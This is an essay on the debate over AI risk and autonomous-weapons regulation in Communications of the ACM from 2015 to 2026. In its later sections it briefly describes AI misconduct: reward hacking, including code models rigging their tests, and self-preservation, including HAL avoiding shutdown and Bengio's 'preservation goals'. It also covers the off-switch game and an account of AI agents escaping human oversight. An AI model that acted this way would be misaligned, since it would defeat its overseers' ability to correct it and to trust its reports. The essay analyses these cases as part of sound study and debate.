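# Communications of the ACM as a forum for debate on AI risk and regulation

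## What the magazine is and how it came to discuss AI risk

*Communications of the ACM* is the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing. It first appeared in 1958, according to ACM, and for decades researchers used it mainly to share technical results. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists have also debated in its opinion pages whether advanced AI systems are dangerous and what governments should do about them.

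ACM publishes journals, gives awards and runs conferences through its special interest groups. Unlike societies in other fields, it has no annual meeting for all its members, as the computer science blog Computational Complexity pointed out in *Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026). The magazine is therefore one of the few things they all share. Dues are $99 a year and include a subscription, for which nonmembers pay $269, according to the July 2026 issue. The magazine's website reports a readership of over 100,000 ACM members, but that is probably closer to the number of subscribers than to the number of people who read the opinion pages.

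James Larus, whom ACM lists as editor-in-chief from 2022 to 2026, began his first column in Communications of the ACM by recalling when the magazine carried the founding papers on Unix, relational databases and RSA encryption, and "everyone in the field read the magazine." Then computing grew, researchers stopped writing for colleagues in other specialties, and the magazine "slipped into torpor." Larus credits its revival to Moshe Vardi, editor-in-chief from 2008 to 2017. Vardi recalled in *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, also published in the magazine, that the new version was to cover "computing and society" as well. The dispute about whether people might lose control of AI fits within that scope.

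ACM's *Editor-in-Chief Appointments* places Communications under the society's Executive Committee, as an exception to the rules for its other magazines. Editors of those magazines generally serve three years, with at most two terms, under the Publications Board. In *New role*, a note on becoming ACM's secretary/treasurer, Tom Crick (2026) explained that the Executive Committee has five members, drawn from a governing Council of 16. ACM's membership directly elects three of the five, who serve as officers for two years.

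In a letter in the July 2026 issue, Larus argued that ACM had turned from a professional society into a publisher, and that its leaders had "tolerated or encouraged" the change. By his figures, which he took from an article on ACM's publications finances, memberships brought in 6% of revenue in 2024 and ACM's online library of papers brought in 77%. The letter is decent evidence that the editor can criticise ACM in its own magazine.

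Access to the magazine also changed under Larus. When he took over, only part of the website was free to read. In March 2024 ACM relaunched the magazine as an open-access publication that appears first on the web, and kept the print edition because many members like it. The relaunch also opened the whole archive, so anyone can now read the older debates for free. An article now counts as published once it is online, and the print version may come months later or never, which can confuse readers following an argument.

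### Opinion, news and refereed articles

A single issue mixes texts of very different standing. The limits below come from Communications of the ACM's *Author Guidelines*.

| Kind of text | Who writes it, and how long it runs | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's letters and columns | The editor-in-chief, senior editors and regular columnists | Opinion |
| Viewpoints, now simply "Opinion" | Outside authors; five pages and ten references at most | Opinion, reviewed before acceptance |
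| Point/Counterpoint | Two opposed authors or teams in the same issue | Opinion |
| Letters to the editor | Readers, in up to 500 words; the original author may reply | Opinion |
| News | Staff and freelance journalists, in up to 2,000 words | Reporting |
| Research and Advances; Practice | Researchers and practitioners; ten pages and 40 references at most | Peer reviewed |
| Research Highlights | Invited authors, who adapt research they have published elsewhere | Chosen by an editorial board |

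ACM reserves the word "refereed" for material that goes through a formal process with at least three reviewers, who are normally anonymous. The magazine's guidelines use a looser phrase, "submissions are peer-reviewed", and make no exception for opinion, so a Viewpoint does get a critical reading before it appears. But the editors ask that "facts or principled arguments" support its position. An author can meet that standard and be wrong, and two authors can meet it while contradicting each other, as they are meant to in a Point/Counterpoint.

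The editors have sought such disagreement. A new chair of the Viewpoints section wrote in the magazine of hoping to "stir some vigorous debate" about the good and ill effects of computing. Under the guidelines, controversial subjects are welcome, but the hundredth article on ChatGPT will face "a very high bar." The magazine still publishes articles on AI. In July 2026, its opinion pages included one by Paulo Garcia on misaligned behavior in language models, meaning behavior that departs from what their makers intended.

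### Peter Neumann and the habit of collecting failures

The magazine's readers had been reading about the dangers of computers long before the argument over AI began, and much of what they read was the work of Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International. In 1976 he founded *Software Engineering Notes*, the newsletter of ACM's special interest group on software engineering. The newsletter's column on computer mishaps led in 1985 to the ACM Risks Forum, an email digest better known as the RISKS Digest. Neumann moderated it for 41 years, according to the magazine's obituary, *In Memoriam* (2026), and at its peak it was one of the most widely read mailing lists on the internet.

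The digest gathers reports of harm, or near harm, to the public from computers and related systems. Neumann set out its rules in RISKS Forum's *RISKS Info* (2017). Contributors email items under their own names and are responsible for their accuracy. The moderator fixes spelling and some grammar, rejects personal attacks, and either sends controversial items through an internal review or rejects them. A correction to a serious error normally runs in a later issue, while the archived copy usually stays unchanged. Although ACM's name is in the digest's title, every item counts as a personal comment, regardless of who employs the contributor.

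By 2026 this traffic included reports about AI. The first item in RISKS Forum's *Risks Digest 34.90* (2026), from March, concerned botched surgeries involving AI. Such a report is good evidence that a kind of failure happens, but it is very weak evidence of how often, because people don't write to RISKS about operations that went well. The same difficulty arises in the later AI debates, where a striking incident can show that a risk is real without showing how large it is.

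Neumann died in May 2026. The last issue on *The RISKS Forum Mailing List* dates from April 12, and in August the list's owners wrote that a group of friends and fellow researchers was looking for a way to continue.

Neumann wrote or edited the magazine's "Inside Risks" column. According to Senki's *In Tribute to Peter G. Neumann (1932–2026)*, it began in 1990 and filled the back cover for 216 consecutive months before becoming roughly quarterly. Senki counts over 230 columns, while the obituary gives the total as more than 250. Neumann's own last piece for the magazine appeared in June 2023. *Computer-Related Risks and Remediation Challenges* (Neumann, 2023) lists technologies with undesirable misuses and looks for remedies. One category, which includes cryptocurrencies, is technology that people apply to problems that are not purely technological.

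His approach is easiest to see in an October 2016 column on automation in Communications of the ACM, which includes airliners among its examples. Neumann observed that the passengers' entertainment system has tended to share a local network with the aircraft's controls, "perhaps without adequate separation." Even if the flight software is perfect, the aircraft may be unsafe, because an intruder who gets into the entertainment system might find a path to the controls. Inspecting either system alone would not reveal this weakness, because it lies in the connection between them. Neumann therefore asked for network security strong enough to isolate flight control from everything else.

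Neumann then extended the analysis to passenger screening, maintenance, pilot training for events that nobody anticipated, and the remotely controlled drones that share the air space. He called this a "total-system" approach and warned that people tend to rely on a few defenses, often ones they added after the last attack, and that this fails when there are too many vulnerabilities.

The same method applies directly if that aircraft has an AI pilot. An investigator would care less about how intelligent the program is than about what data reaches it, what else is on its network, who maintains it, and whether the human pilots can take over when it does something strange. The AI is one more component, and it can fail by itself or through its connections to the rest.

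A year later, "Inside Risks" addressed AI explicitly with an article by David Lorge Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering. *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* drew lessons from incidents in the early days of the field and discussed Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that kept up a conversation by turning the user's words back into questions. Parnas thought that programs built with AI methods, rather than from solid mathematical models, would be untrustworthy. His concern was with individual components, while Neumann had looked at the connections between them. The two concerns are related because a designer cannot build a dependable system around a part whose behavior nobody can predict.

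The response to the column also shows how the letters page works. Uri Kartoun, a reader in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote in to propose an equation for the risk of AI, modeled on the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate how many civilizations in the galaxy might be sending signals. Kartoun also attributed to Parnas the fear that AI could make humans superfluous. In his reply, printed directly below the letter in Communications of the ACM's *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, Parnas said he had only reported that fear and did not share it. He added that nobody had properly defined "artificial intelligence," and that without a definition no formula could reliably predict the risk of using it.

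That reply works well against a single formula for all of AI but less well against risk estimates in general, because an engineer can measure how often a particular braking system fails to detect a pedestrian without defining intelligence. Still, Parnas had distinguished the fear that AI will be too capable from the fear that people will trust it when it isn't capable enough, a distinction that recurs often in the magazine.

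### Where ACM itself takes a position

None of the texts above represents ACM's official position. The society states its positions chiefly through its code of ethics and its Technology Policy Council, which has worked alongside separate committees for the United States and Europe. The same people sometimes have roles in both the magazine and ACM's policy work. In July 2026, for example, Jeanna Matthews co-chaired both the policy council and the magazine's opinion section. Articles that Matthews accepts for the magazine still express their authors' opinions, not ACM's.

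The ACM Code of Ethics sets out what the society expects of computing professionals. ACM adopted the current version in 2018, replacing one from 1992. Its first principle is that members should contribute to society and human well-being, giving more weight to the interests of the least advantaged when interests conflict. The second is to avoid harm. The code defines harm as negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust," and its examples include physical and mental injury and damage to reputation and the environment. People who cause harm despite good intentions, including while doing assigned work, must undo or reduce it as far as possible. Members must also report signs of danger in a system. Under the code, whistleblowing may be necessary if their superiors do nothing, but careless reporting can itself cause harm.

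The code is brief but fairly strict on AI. Under it, professionals should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine learning systems, which learn their behavior from data. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently while it is in use, or not deploy it. Read literally, this rule is demanding for any large language model. The code doesn't specify what counts as "frequently" or who decides whether a prediction is reliable enough.

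The official policy statements deal more with institutions than with individual engineers. In 2017 ACM's American and European policy bodies published seven principles on algorithmic transparency and accountability, when banks, employers and courts were already using software to help make decisions about people. The boldest of the seven makes an institution responsible for its algorithms' decisions even if it cannot explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. Others call for ways to question a decision and for records that an auditor could check. In 2022 the Technology Policy Council published a list of nine principles, adding that the people who build and run such a system need the competence and authority to do so and should limit its environmental impact.

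A statement on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) followed in 2023. It states that high-risk AI systems should operate only with clear safeguards, including a human in the loop, and broad agreement among those affected that the benefits will substantially outweigh the harms. It also calls on providers to keep public repositories where people can record errors, much as Neumann had done by email since 1985.

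The council also publishes shorter technical briefs. One, with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman as lead author, concluded that algorithmic systems cannot be perfectly safe but that governments and others could take achievable steps to make them safer, VentureBeat reported in *As AI booms, reducing risks of algorithmic systems is a must*.

This is a respectable body of policy, but Larus thinks few people outside ACM have noticed it. In his July 2026 letter, he wrote that the society "rarely articulates positions on important topics" and that he had not seen its name in the recent "furious debates" about the future of AI. ACM's members have been more vocal, arguing under their own names in the magazine's opinion pages over whether advanced AI could become a danger to humanity.

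## Whether advanced AI is a danger: the argument from 2015 to 2026

In October 2015 the magazine ran *Rise of Concerns about AI*, a three-page Viewpoint by the AI researchers Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz (2015). Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for the field. Horvitz, a former AAAI president, directed Microsoft's research lab in Redmond. Over the previous year, several famous people, mostly from outside computer science, had warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Dietterich and Horvitz tried to sort out which of these fears their colleagues should share.

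### The 2015 list

Dietterich and Horvitz doubted the most dramatic scenario, the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which an AI system designs a more intelligent one, which designs a better one again, until machines have far surpassed people. They thought this ran counter to what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. They made the point in one sentence, without an example, but exponentially hard problems can illustrate it. For some problems, the best known methods take about 2ⁿ steps, where n is the size of the problem. A computer twice as fast can then handle a problem only one unit larger in the same time, and one a thousand times as fast can handle a problem about ten units larger. If designing smarter machines is like that, each generation will gain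 less than the last and the explosion will die out.

This objection is weaker than it looks. Complexity results mostly concern exact answers to the hardest cases, while an engineer only needs a design that beats the previous one. The same limits apply to human researchers, who have still improved computers enormously. There may well be a ceiling, but nothing in the theory puts it near human ability. Dietterich and Horvitz admitted that nobody had studied the question formally, and allowed that self-design could still produce "significant jumps in competencies."

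Their other scenario, which has held up better, is an autonomous system that controls something dangerous, such as a machine that synthesizes biological molecules, a big share of the financial markets or a large weapons system. Without careful oversight and failsafes, such a system could do great harm, and it "would not need to be particularly intelligent" to do so. For this reason they wanted computer scientists, even those who judged the risk very small and far off, to keep studying loss of control "via any pathway."

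Most of the article, though, is about five more immediate risks. The first is bugs. Engineers know how to test autopilot software, but they find it harder to guarantee the behavior of a program that learned from data, especially in new situations. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested having a second process monitor the program, compare its behavior with the designers' intentions, and intervene or raise an alarm. They also worried about cyberattacks, including tampering with a system's training data or built-in preferences.

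Dietterich and Horvitz named the next risk after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't stop it. A self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles an hour, even with people crossing the road. A system therefore has to work out what people mean and know when to stop and ask. Shared control is also a risk, even when the machine works properly. A pilot who suddenly takes over from an autopilot may not know what the aircraft is doing, and such misunderstandings have led to accidents. Finally, Dietterich and Horvitz cited evidence that AI-based automation was at least partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and median wages, and they wanted economists and policymakers involved.

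The Sorcerer's Apprentice problem fits awkwardly in a list of near-term problems, because Dietterich and Horvitz themselves observed that many stories of runaway superintelligence are variations on it. If they are right, the speeding car and the runaway superintelligence have the same flaw, which does more damage as the system becomes more capable. They treated the mild version as urgent and the severe one as remote, but didn't say at what point one becomes the other.

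### The skeptics of 2017

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, thought even this conceded too much to the alarmists. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy (2017) argued that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb, and that they threaten individual people rather than humanity.

Bundy mainly objected to the idea of intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, with animals at fixed points along it and AI climbing steadily past them. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI systems sit at points where no animal has ever been. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, not even move the pieces. AlphaGo had the same limits with Go. People who see such a program win assume it must be clever in other ways, then trust it with work it can't do. A medical program, for example, might recommend the wrong treatment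 for a disease outside its range. Bundy therefore wanted systems to contain a model of their own limits, warn users when a task falls outside those limits, and explain their reasoning.

He made one large exception, saying that a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people were stupid enough to let it launch weapons of mass destruction. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. The system would have had only seconds to react, too little time for a human decision. Earlier warning systems had reacted to a moonrise and a flock of geese, but a person had been there to call off the response.

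That exception seriously weakens the claim in the title. If a stupid machine with enough power can start a nuclear war, the danger depends on how much power people hand over, which is close to what Dietterich and Horvitz had written. Bundy read their five risks as cases of AI being too dumb. This is reasonable for bugs but less so for the Apprentice, since a car that misunderstands its passenger is more dangerous when it is better at driving fast. And if intelligence really has many dimensions, a system doesn't need to beat people at everything to do serious harm, and being very good at breaking into computers might be enough.

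Myriam Abramson, a reader in Arlington, Virginia, objected that Bundy's four examples were narrow systems that did not represent the field. DeepMind, she wrote, already had a game-playing program that could see the board and move the pieces on it. She expected new learning methods to reduce the need for human labeling and lead toward software capable of improving itself. Bundy replied that she had illustrated his point by extrapolating from spectacular success in a narrow area to success everywhere. General intelligence, he wrote, "still looks distant." On the evidence available in 2017, he probably had the stronger argument. Abramson described where AI was heading but gave no reason why that should lead to danger, beyond saying that smart machines threaten humanity "in indirect ways."

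*Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, another skeptical Viewpoint, presents AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. It argues that machines have no minds, so there is no "they" to take over. It treats stories of robots running amok as descriptions of "design problems". If the computer HAL 9000 kills its crew to avoid being switched off, its designers failed to order its goals properly. The proposed remedies are practical, such as certification exams before release and a safe mode that a machine enters when it leaves its intended surroundings. The people who worry about HAL mostly agree that it is a design problem, but they think nobody knows how to solve it.

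Other skeptics in the magazine criticized the quality of the evidence. They argued that the case for existential risk rested only on logical possibility, which is true of plenty of disasters. Scientists understand the mechanisms of climate change and gene editing well enough to estimate the threat and plan a response, but they could do neither for superintelligence. This was a reasonable criticism of the literature of the time, but it does not support the further conclusion that the probability was exceedingly small, because a risk that nobody can estimate might also be large.

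David Parnas's "Inside Risks" column in the October 2017 Communications of the ACM dealt less with the future than with how AI programmers work. As a student at Carnegie Mellon, he had come across a thesis that defined a heuristic program as one that "does not always get the right answer." People can use rules of thumb safely, he wrote, because most of them will refuse to do something stupid even if a rule calls for it, but a computer will do it anyway. He later sat on the committee for a thesis about a program that supposedly understood drawings and questions about them, and he kept finding inputs that broke it. The supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that "the system was not designed for antagonistic users."

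Parnas regarded machine learning as a familiar technique, a kind of statistical classification that may fail in unusual situations. He allowed heuristics in two cases: when several answers are acceptable and the heuristic merely chooses among them, and when it speeds up a search that will either find a solution or establish that there isn't one. The second exception may allow more than he intended. It nearly covers a language model that suggests proofs to a separate proof checker, since the checker rejects the bad ones. His warning applies in full to a chatbot that gives medical advice, because it has no comparable check on its answers.

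His technical judgments have fared worse. He wrote that conventional programs generally beat neural networks, and he cited the distorted letters in CAPTCHAs as proof that machines could not read well. Nobody has since written a conventional program that can hold a conversation or translate a novel as a large neural network can. But he also warned that programs that almost always work are dangerous because people come to depend on them, and better performance makes that problem worse.

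Uri Kartoun, the reader who proposed an equation for AI risk, also wrote in Communications of the ACM that swords, rope and horses had let a handful of leaders control vast populations. He concluded that simple devices could be a much greater threat than "any undefined super AI." History supports his claim about swords, rope and horses, but the comparison leaves out what worried others about AI, which was a system whose aims people would have to work out.

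### What Stuart Russell wrote, and where

The skeptics mostly argued with Hawking, Good and Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who predicted a "singularity" by 2045 based on the growth of computing power. They seldom had to answer the version of the argument that Stuart Russell was developing at Berkeley. Russell co-wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. According to AIhub's *Stuart J. Russell wins 2025 AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AAAI gave him the award for his work on "provably beneficial AI" and his leadership in creating the field of AI safety.

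The magazine printed almost none of this work. The dblp bibliography *Stuart Russell 0001*, which runs to the start of 2026, lists well over a hundred conference papers but only two items in Communications. One is a single-page introduction to other people's research, which Russell wrote with Lawrence Saul in 2009. The other is a July 2015 review article, *Unifying Logic and Probability*, on a technical problem in how machines represent knowledge. Also in 2015, Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and others signed an open letter on research priorities for beneficial AI, but it appeared in AAAI's *AI Magazine*.

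In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) started from the problem of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. AI researchers build systems to pursue a fixed, known objective, and he argued that this becomes untenable in the real world because people can't specify their objectives completely and correctly. He proposed that machines should be uncertain about the true objective.

*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 conference paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, shows why that might help. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner knows which case is real, the bad outcome never happens and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving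 the owner in control of the switch. In general, for an action of unknown value *U*, deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the larger of E[*U*] and 0.

A robot that is already certain gains nothing by deferring, and the advantage can disappear if the owner often judges badly. The result also doesn't explain how to build such uncertainty into a large neural network. Still, it states the HAL problem mathematically, and the magazine's skeptics would have found it harder to dismiss than Kurzweil's growth curves.

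### From worries to engineering problems

Meanwhile, the problems on the 2015 list were becoming ordinary research topics, and the magazine's technical articles covered them. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, addressed bugs by describing what it would take to prove that a system with learned parts meets its specification. Writing the specification is often an obstacle, because something like a pedestrian is very hard to define mathematically. In a 2018 article on attacks, Ian Goodfellow, Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot explained how an attacker, even without access to the training data, can cause a trained model to give the wrong answer by slightly changing an input, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice.

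Ben Shneiderman addressed human control in a 2021 opinion article on responsible AI, recommending practices such as audit trails, which let investigators find out afterwards what a system did. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI*, from the same year, called for extending formal verification to systems that are probabilistic and depend on data. The worry about AI's economic effects could not become an engineering problem in the same way, and Moshe Vardi took it up in his columns.

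Dietterich and Horvitz also missed several things. Their five risks don't include fairness, which Alexandra Chouldechova and Aaron Roth surveyed in 2020. Reasonable statistical definitions of fairness can conflict, so a system may be unable to satisfy them all. The five risks also leave out interpretability, meaning whether people can understand why a model gave an answer. Zachary Lipton complained in 2018 that researchers used the word for several things, and Mengnan Du, Ninghao Liu and Xia Hu reviewed the available techniques in 2020. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021 that every dataset come with a datasheet recording how its makers collected it and what it is suitable for. Roy Schwartz and colleagues wanted researchers to report how much computing their results required, partly because of the energy involved.

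These articles made the risks easier to work on. They don't settle how likely a catastrophe is, and mostly don't try to.

### After ChatGPT

In 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz said that warnings about AI came mostly from outside computer science. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed that. By May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared ACM's 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and others signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). In May 2026 Bengio was still arguing that the race between AI companies could bring extinction closer by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

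Signatures like these deserve some weight, since the signers know the technology and some have money at stake in it. But they are weak evidence about the size of the risk, because a one-sentence statement contains no argument to check.

Vardi devoted a 2024 column in the magazine to the AI community's worries, and in June of that year Horvitz returned to the subject with three co-authors in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024). All four had led the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that commissions regular reports on AI's effects. The paper lists ten priorities. Several follow on from 2015, including research on safety and reliability and close monitoring of jobs. Others are new, such as action against disinformation, diplomacy that includes authoritarian governments, and attention to people's psychological dependence on AI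 companions.

The tenth priority, on catastrophic outcomes, shows how far Horvitz had moved. In 2015 he and Dietterich wanted deeper study of whether superintelligence or anything else could lead to "even temporary losses of control," with safety practices to follow if that study found a significant risk. The 2024 article argues for safeguards now, and the outcomes it lists for scrutiny include engineered pathogens, "inescapable dependencies" and "irrevocable losses of human control." It also calls for laws that would keep powerful systems off the market if they don't meet standards of due diligence, whereas the only policies under discussion in 2015 were economic.

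Horvitz and colleagues don't explain the change. They give no probability and never return to the complexity argument, though they ask for research into sudden jumps in ability as models grow. The most likely reason for the change is that Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had seen what the new models could do. The recommendation also lacks the detail a regulator would need, because "due diligence" could mean a week of testing or a mathematical proof. Horvitz and his three colleagues admitted that their list was high-level and broad.

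By 2025 an article in the magazine could reach alarming conclusions about AI without assuming superintelligence. *Three AI Futures* (2025) rejects Kurzweil's forecast that humans and machines will merge. It doubts that language models, which make things up, can grow into general intelligence, or that intelligence is entirely computable, since nobody knows how to represent common sense in a form a computer can process. Yet it calls an "automation singularity" built from AI agents a "disturbing threat."

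In this scenario, the danger develops through ordinary office software. Organizations first let AI assist their workers, then run whole processes, then whole companies, and finally parts of government. At each step, fewer people can make exceptions, a problem already familiar to customers who have tried to get past a customer service bot. Eventually, AI systems without human oversight set their own goals for large networks and cut off people who don't comply.

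The article usefully adds to the debate by describing a loss of control that requires neither a rebellion nor a single dramatic event. This resembles the "inescapable dependencies" of the year before. The evidence gets thin toward the end. Bad customer service and data breaches are well documented, but they are failures of companies that could still hire more staff. The article asserts with little argument that such failures lead to machines that choose their own goals, a step skeptics have always disputed.

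The older skepticism also continued. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, the fifth part of a series on the history of AI, describes the field's past as mainly one of disappointment, in which programs that impressed on toy problems failed to scale up to practical ones. Bundy had reasoned similarly, writing that he had "lived through too many AI hype cycles" to expect the latest to deliver. A record of failure is a good reason to doubt the next promise until the systems do scale. Parnas hasn't changed his view either. The abstract for his keynote *Regulation of AI and Other Untrustworthy Software* states that AI software "has always been, and always will be, untrustworthy."

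### The predictions in 2026

AI has become less narrow than Bundy predicted. He expected systems "super-intelligent in a narrow area and incredibly dumb everywhere else," but a single large language model can now translate, write programs and answer questions about law or medicine, though nobody built it for any one of those jobs. He was right that abilities would be uneven, since the same model can write a working program and then cite a source that doesn't exist. The progress so far looks like the jumps in competence that Dietterich and Horvitz allowed for, not an intelligence explosion.

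Their warning about misread instructions has held up best. Systems that learn by maximizing a score often find ways to raise it that their designers never wanted. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled in a lagoon and kept hitting the same targets for points. Language models that write code have since done much the same by rigging the tests meant to check their work. This is the Apprentice's problem again, and more capable models are better at finding such loopholes.

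## Whether to ban autonomous weapons and how to regulate AI

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control," and by December more than 20,000 people had signed it. In October, Dietterich and Horvitz raised an autonomous system in charge of weapons as one of several dangers. The magazine followed up in December with a Point/Counterpoint, *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them.

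### Goose against Arkin

Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, the group that coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons before any country had them. He expected an arms race, because countries would feel they had to acquire the weapons if their rivals did. He also thought governments would go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk.

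Goose doubted that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war. These laws require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and they forbid attacks when the expected harm to civilians outweighs the military gain. The second rule, proportionality, depends so much on context that a small change in the facts can change whether an attack is lawful. If a robot breaks the law, it is hard to say whether the operator, the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer should be held responsible.

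He also relied on the Martens Clause, a provision of the Geneva Conventions and other treaties that appeals to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience." As evidence of the public conscience, he reported that most people he had spoken to reacted with revulsion. This is weak evidence, because the people who meet a campaigner against killer robots are not a random sample of the public.

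Goose cited the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers as a precedent. The United States and others opposed it at first, then concluded that their armies would be better off if nobody had the weapon. He preferred a ban to restrictions because armies would be tempted to stretch restrictions during battle, and because a ban stigmatizes a weapon even among countries that haven't signed it.

Ronald Arkin (2015), director of the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Georgia Tech, wrote that human soldiers have slaughtered civilians for millennia and that the pace of modern war makes it unreasonable to expect much better of them. He thought robots might eventually improve on this poor record.

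A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. It doesn't get angry, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin also hoped robots would avoid "scenario fulfillment," in which people fit what they see to what they expect. This contributed to the *USS Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He would limit the robots to narrow missions such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter. They would work alongside soldiers, with a human override, and in wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency. He supported a moratorium until researchers knew whether the benefits were real.

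In 2015, Goose's proposed ban and Arkin's proposed moratorium would have stopped the same weapons. Their main disagreement was about research. Arkin needed years of work on robots that decide when to fire before his moratorium could be lifted, but Goose's treaty would outlaw any research useful only for such weapons. The ban would therefore keep anyone from finding out whether Arkin was right, while the moratorium would eventually allow somebody to build a working prototype, when an arms race would be hard to stop.

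Arkin's evidence was also one-sided, since he gave plenty on soldiers' crimes but no data on how robots would behave. He ended by saying that researchers who think robots can never outdo soldiers in narrow battlefield situations must think AI in general is unattainable. That doesn't follow, because a person can expect very capable machines and still expect some armies to aim them at civilians.

### Doubts about both sides

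In his editorial in the same issue, *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Vardi was skeptical of both men. He thought "autonomous" was too vague a word to base a ban on, and he used *The Terminator* to show it. In the film, a separate AI network called Skynet chooses the cyborg assassin's victim, so by the open letter's definition the Terminator is not autonomous and resembles a missile that needs no guidance after launch. Real attacks also result from many decisions, some by people and some by machines, which makes it nearly impossible to say which of them caused a death. Vardi replied to Arkin that weapons designers mainly pursue lethality and would treat protecting civilians as "a minor goal at best."

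The point about vagueness is correct, but a treaty can still ban the clear cases and leave the rest to argument. Proportionality is vague too, and armies have lawyers who apply it. The point about designers is harder to answer, although Vardi gave no evidence for it. Armies have spent heavily on precision, which can spare civilians, but largely because accurate bombs destroy more targets.

Bjarte Østvold, a reader in Oslo, argued in a letter that the ACM Code of Ethics, with its duties to promote well-being and avoid harm, already offered a way out of Vardi's "philosophical logjam." The code can't settle the matter, because Arkin also claimed to be reducing harm. Østvold's direct objections to Arkin were stronger. He pointed out that Arkin assumed only benevolent forces would use the robots, and that Arkin's reasons supported the simpler option of putting automatic safeguards on weapons that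 people control.

That second objection is very strong. A safeguard that blocks fire on a hospital offers much of the benefit Arkin wanted, without letting a machine start an attack. The advantage of not having to fear for one's life doesn't require autonomy either, because the operator of a remote-controlled robot isn't in danger. The remaining advantages of autonomy are mostly speed and the ability to keep fighting when the enemy jams the radio link, which are military rather than humanitarian.

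### Wallach's plan and the treaty talks

Wendell Wallach (2017), in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, supported a ban but explained why Goose's precedent was weak. A blinding laser is a particular device whose use is fairly easy to prove afterwards, whereas lethal autonomy is "a feature set" that engineers can add to almost any weapon. The difference between a permitted robot and a forbidden one may be a few lines of code, which an army could remove before an inspection and put back the next day.

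Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, proposed a ten-point plan to get around these obstacles. Diplomats would begin with a moral principle instead of a definition: machines should not make life-and-death decisions about humans. They would insist that a person authorize each attack in real time, ask national leaders to declare that autonomous weapons violate existing law, and develop guidelines by working through ambiguous cases. They would also stress that such weapons sometimes behave unpredictably and are very hard to test.

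Wallach argued that campaigners should start with a case that nearly everyone would ban, such as an autonomous weapon that can launch nuclear warheads, and use it to argue for a broad prohibition. He accepted exceptions for defenses against incoming missiles, and possibly later for other uses, such as protecting refugees. Anyone who wanted an exception would have to show that the weapon could be controlled and accept responsibility for it.

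This last idea is the best in the plan because it makes a weapon's owner prove that the weapon isn't dangerous, whereas supporters of a ban ordinarily have to prove that each weapon is. But the plan only postpones the problem of definition. Wallach gave the example of a walking robot that carries explosives to a military outpost that has become a makeshift hospital by the time the robot arrives. Real-time authorization would prevent the disaster, but the same thing can happen with a cruise missile, and no major power will give those up.

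Even specialists sort existing weapons differently. Wallach listed Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, among the autonomous weapons that need an exception. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, an AI researcher, gave it as an example of a weapon under human command in Issues in Science and Technology's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*

In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Vagueness proved to be less of an obstacle than Vardi had expected, and the refusal of military powers to accept binding rules a bigger one.

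The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At the convention's November conference in Geneva, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiations on binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

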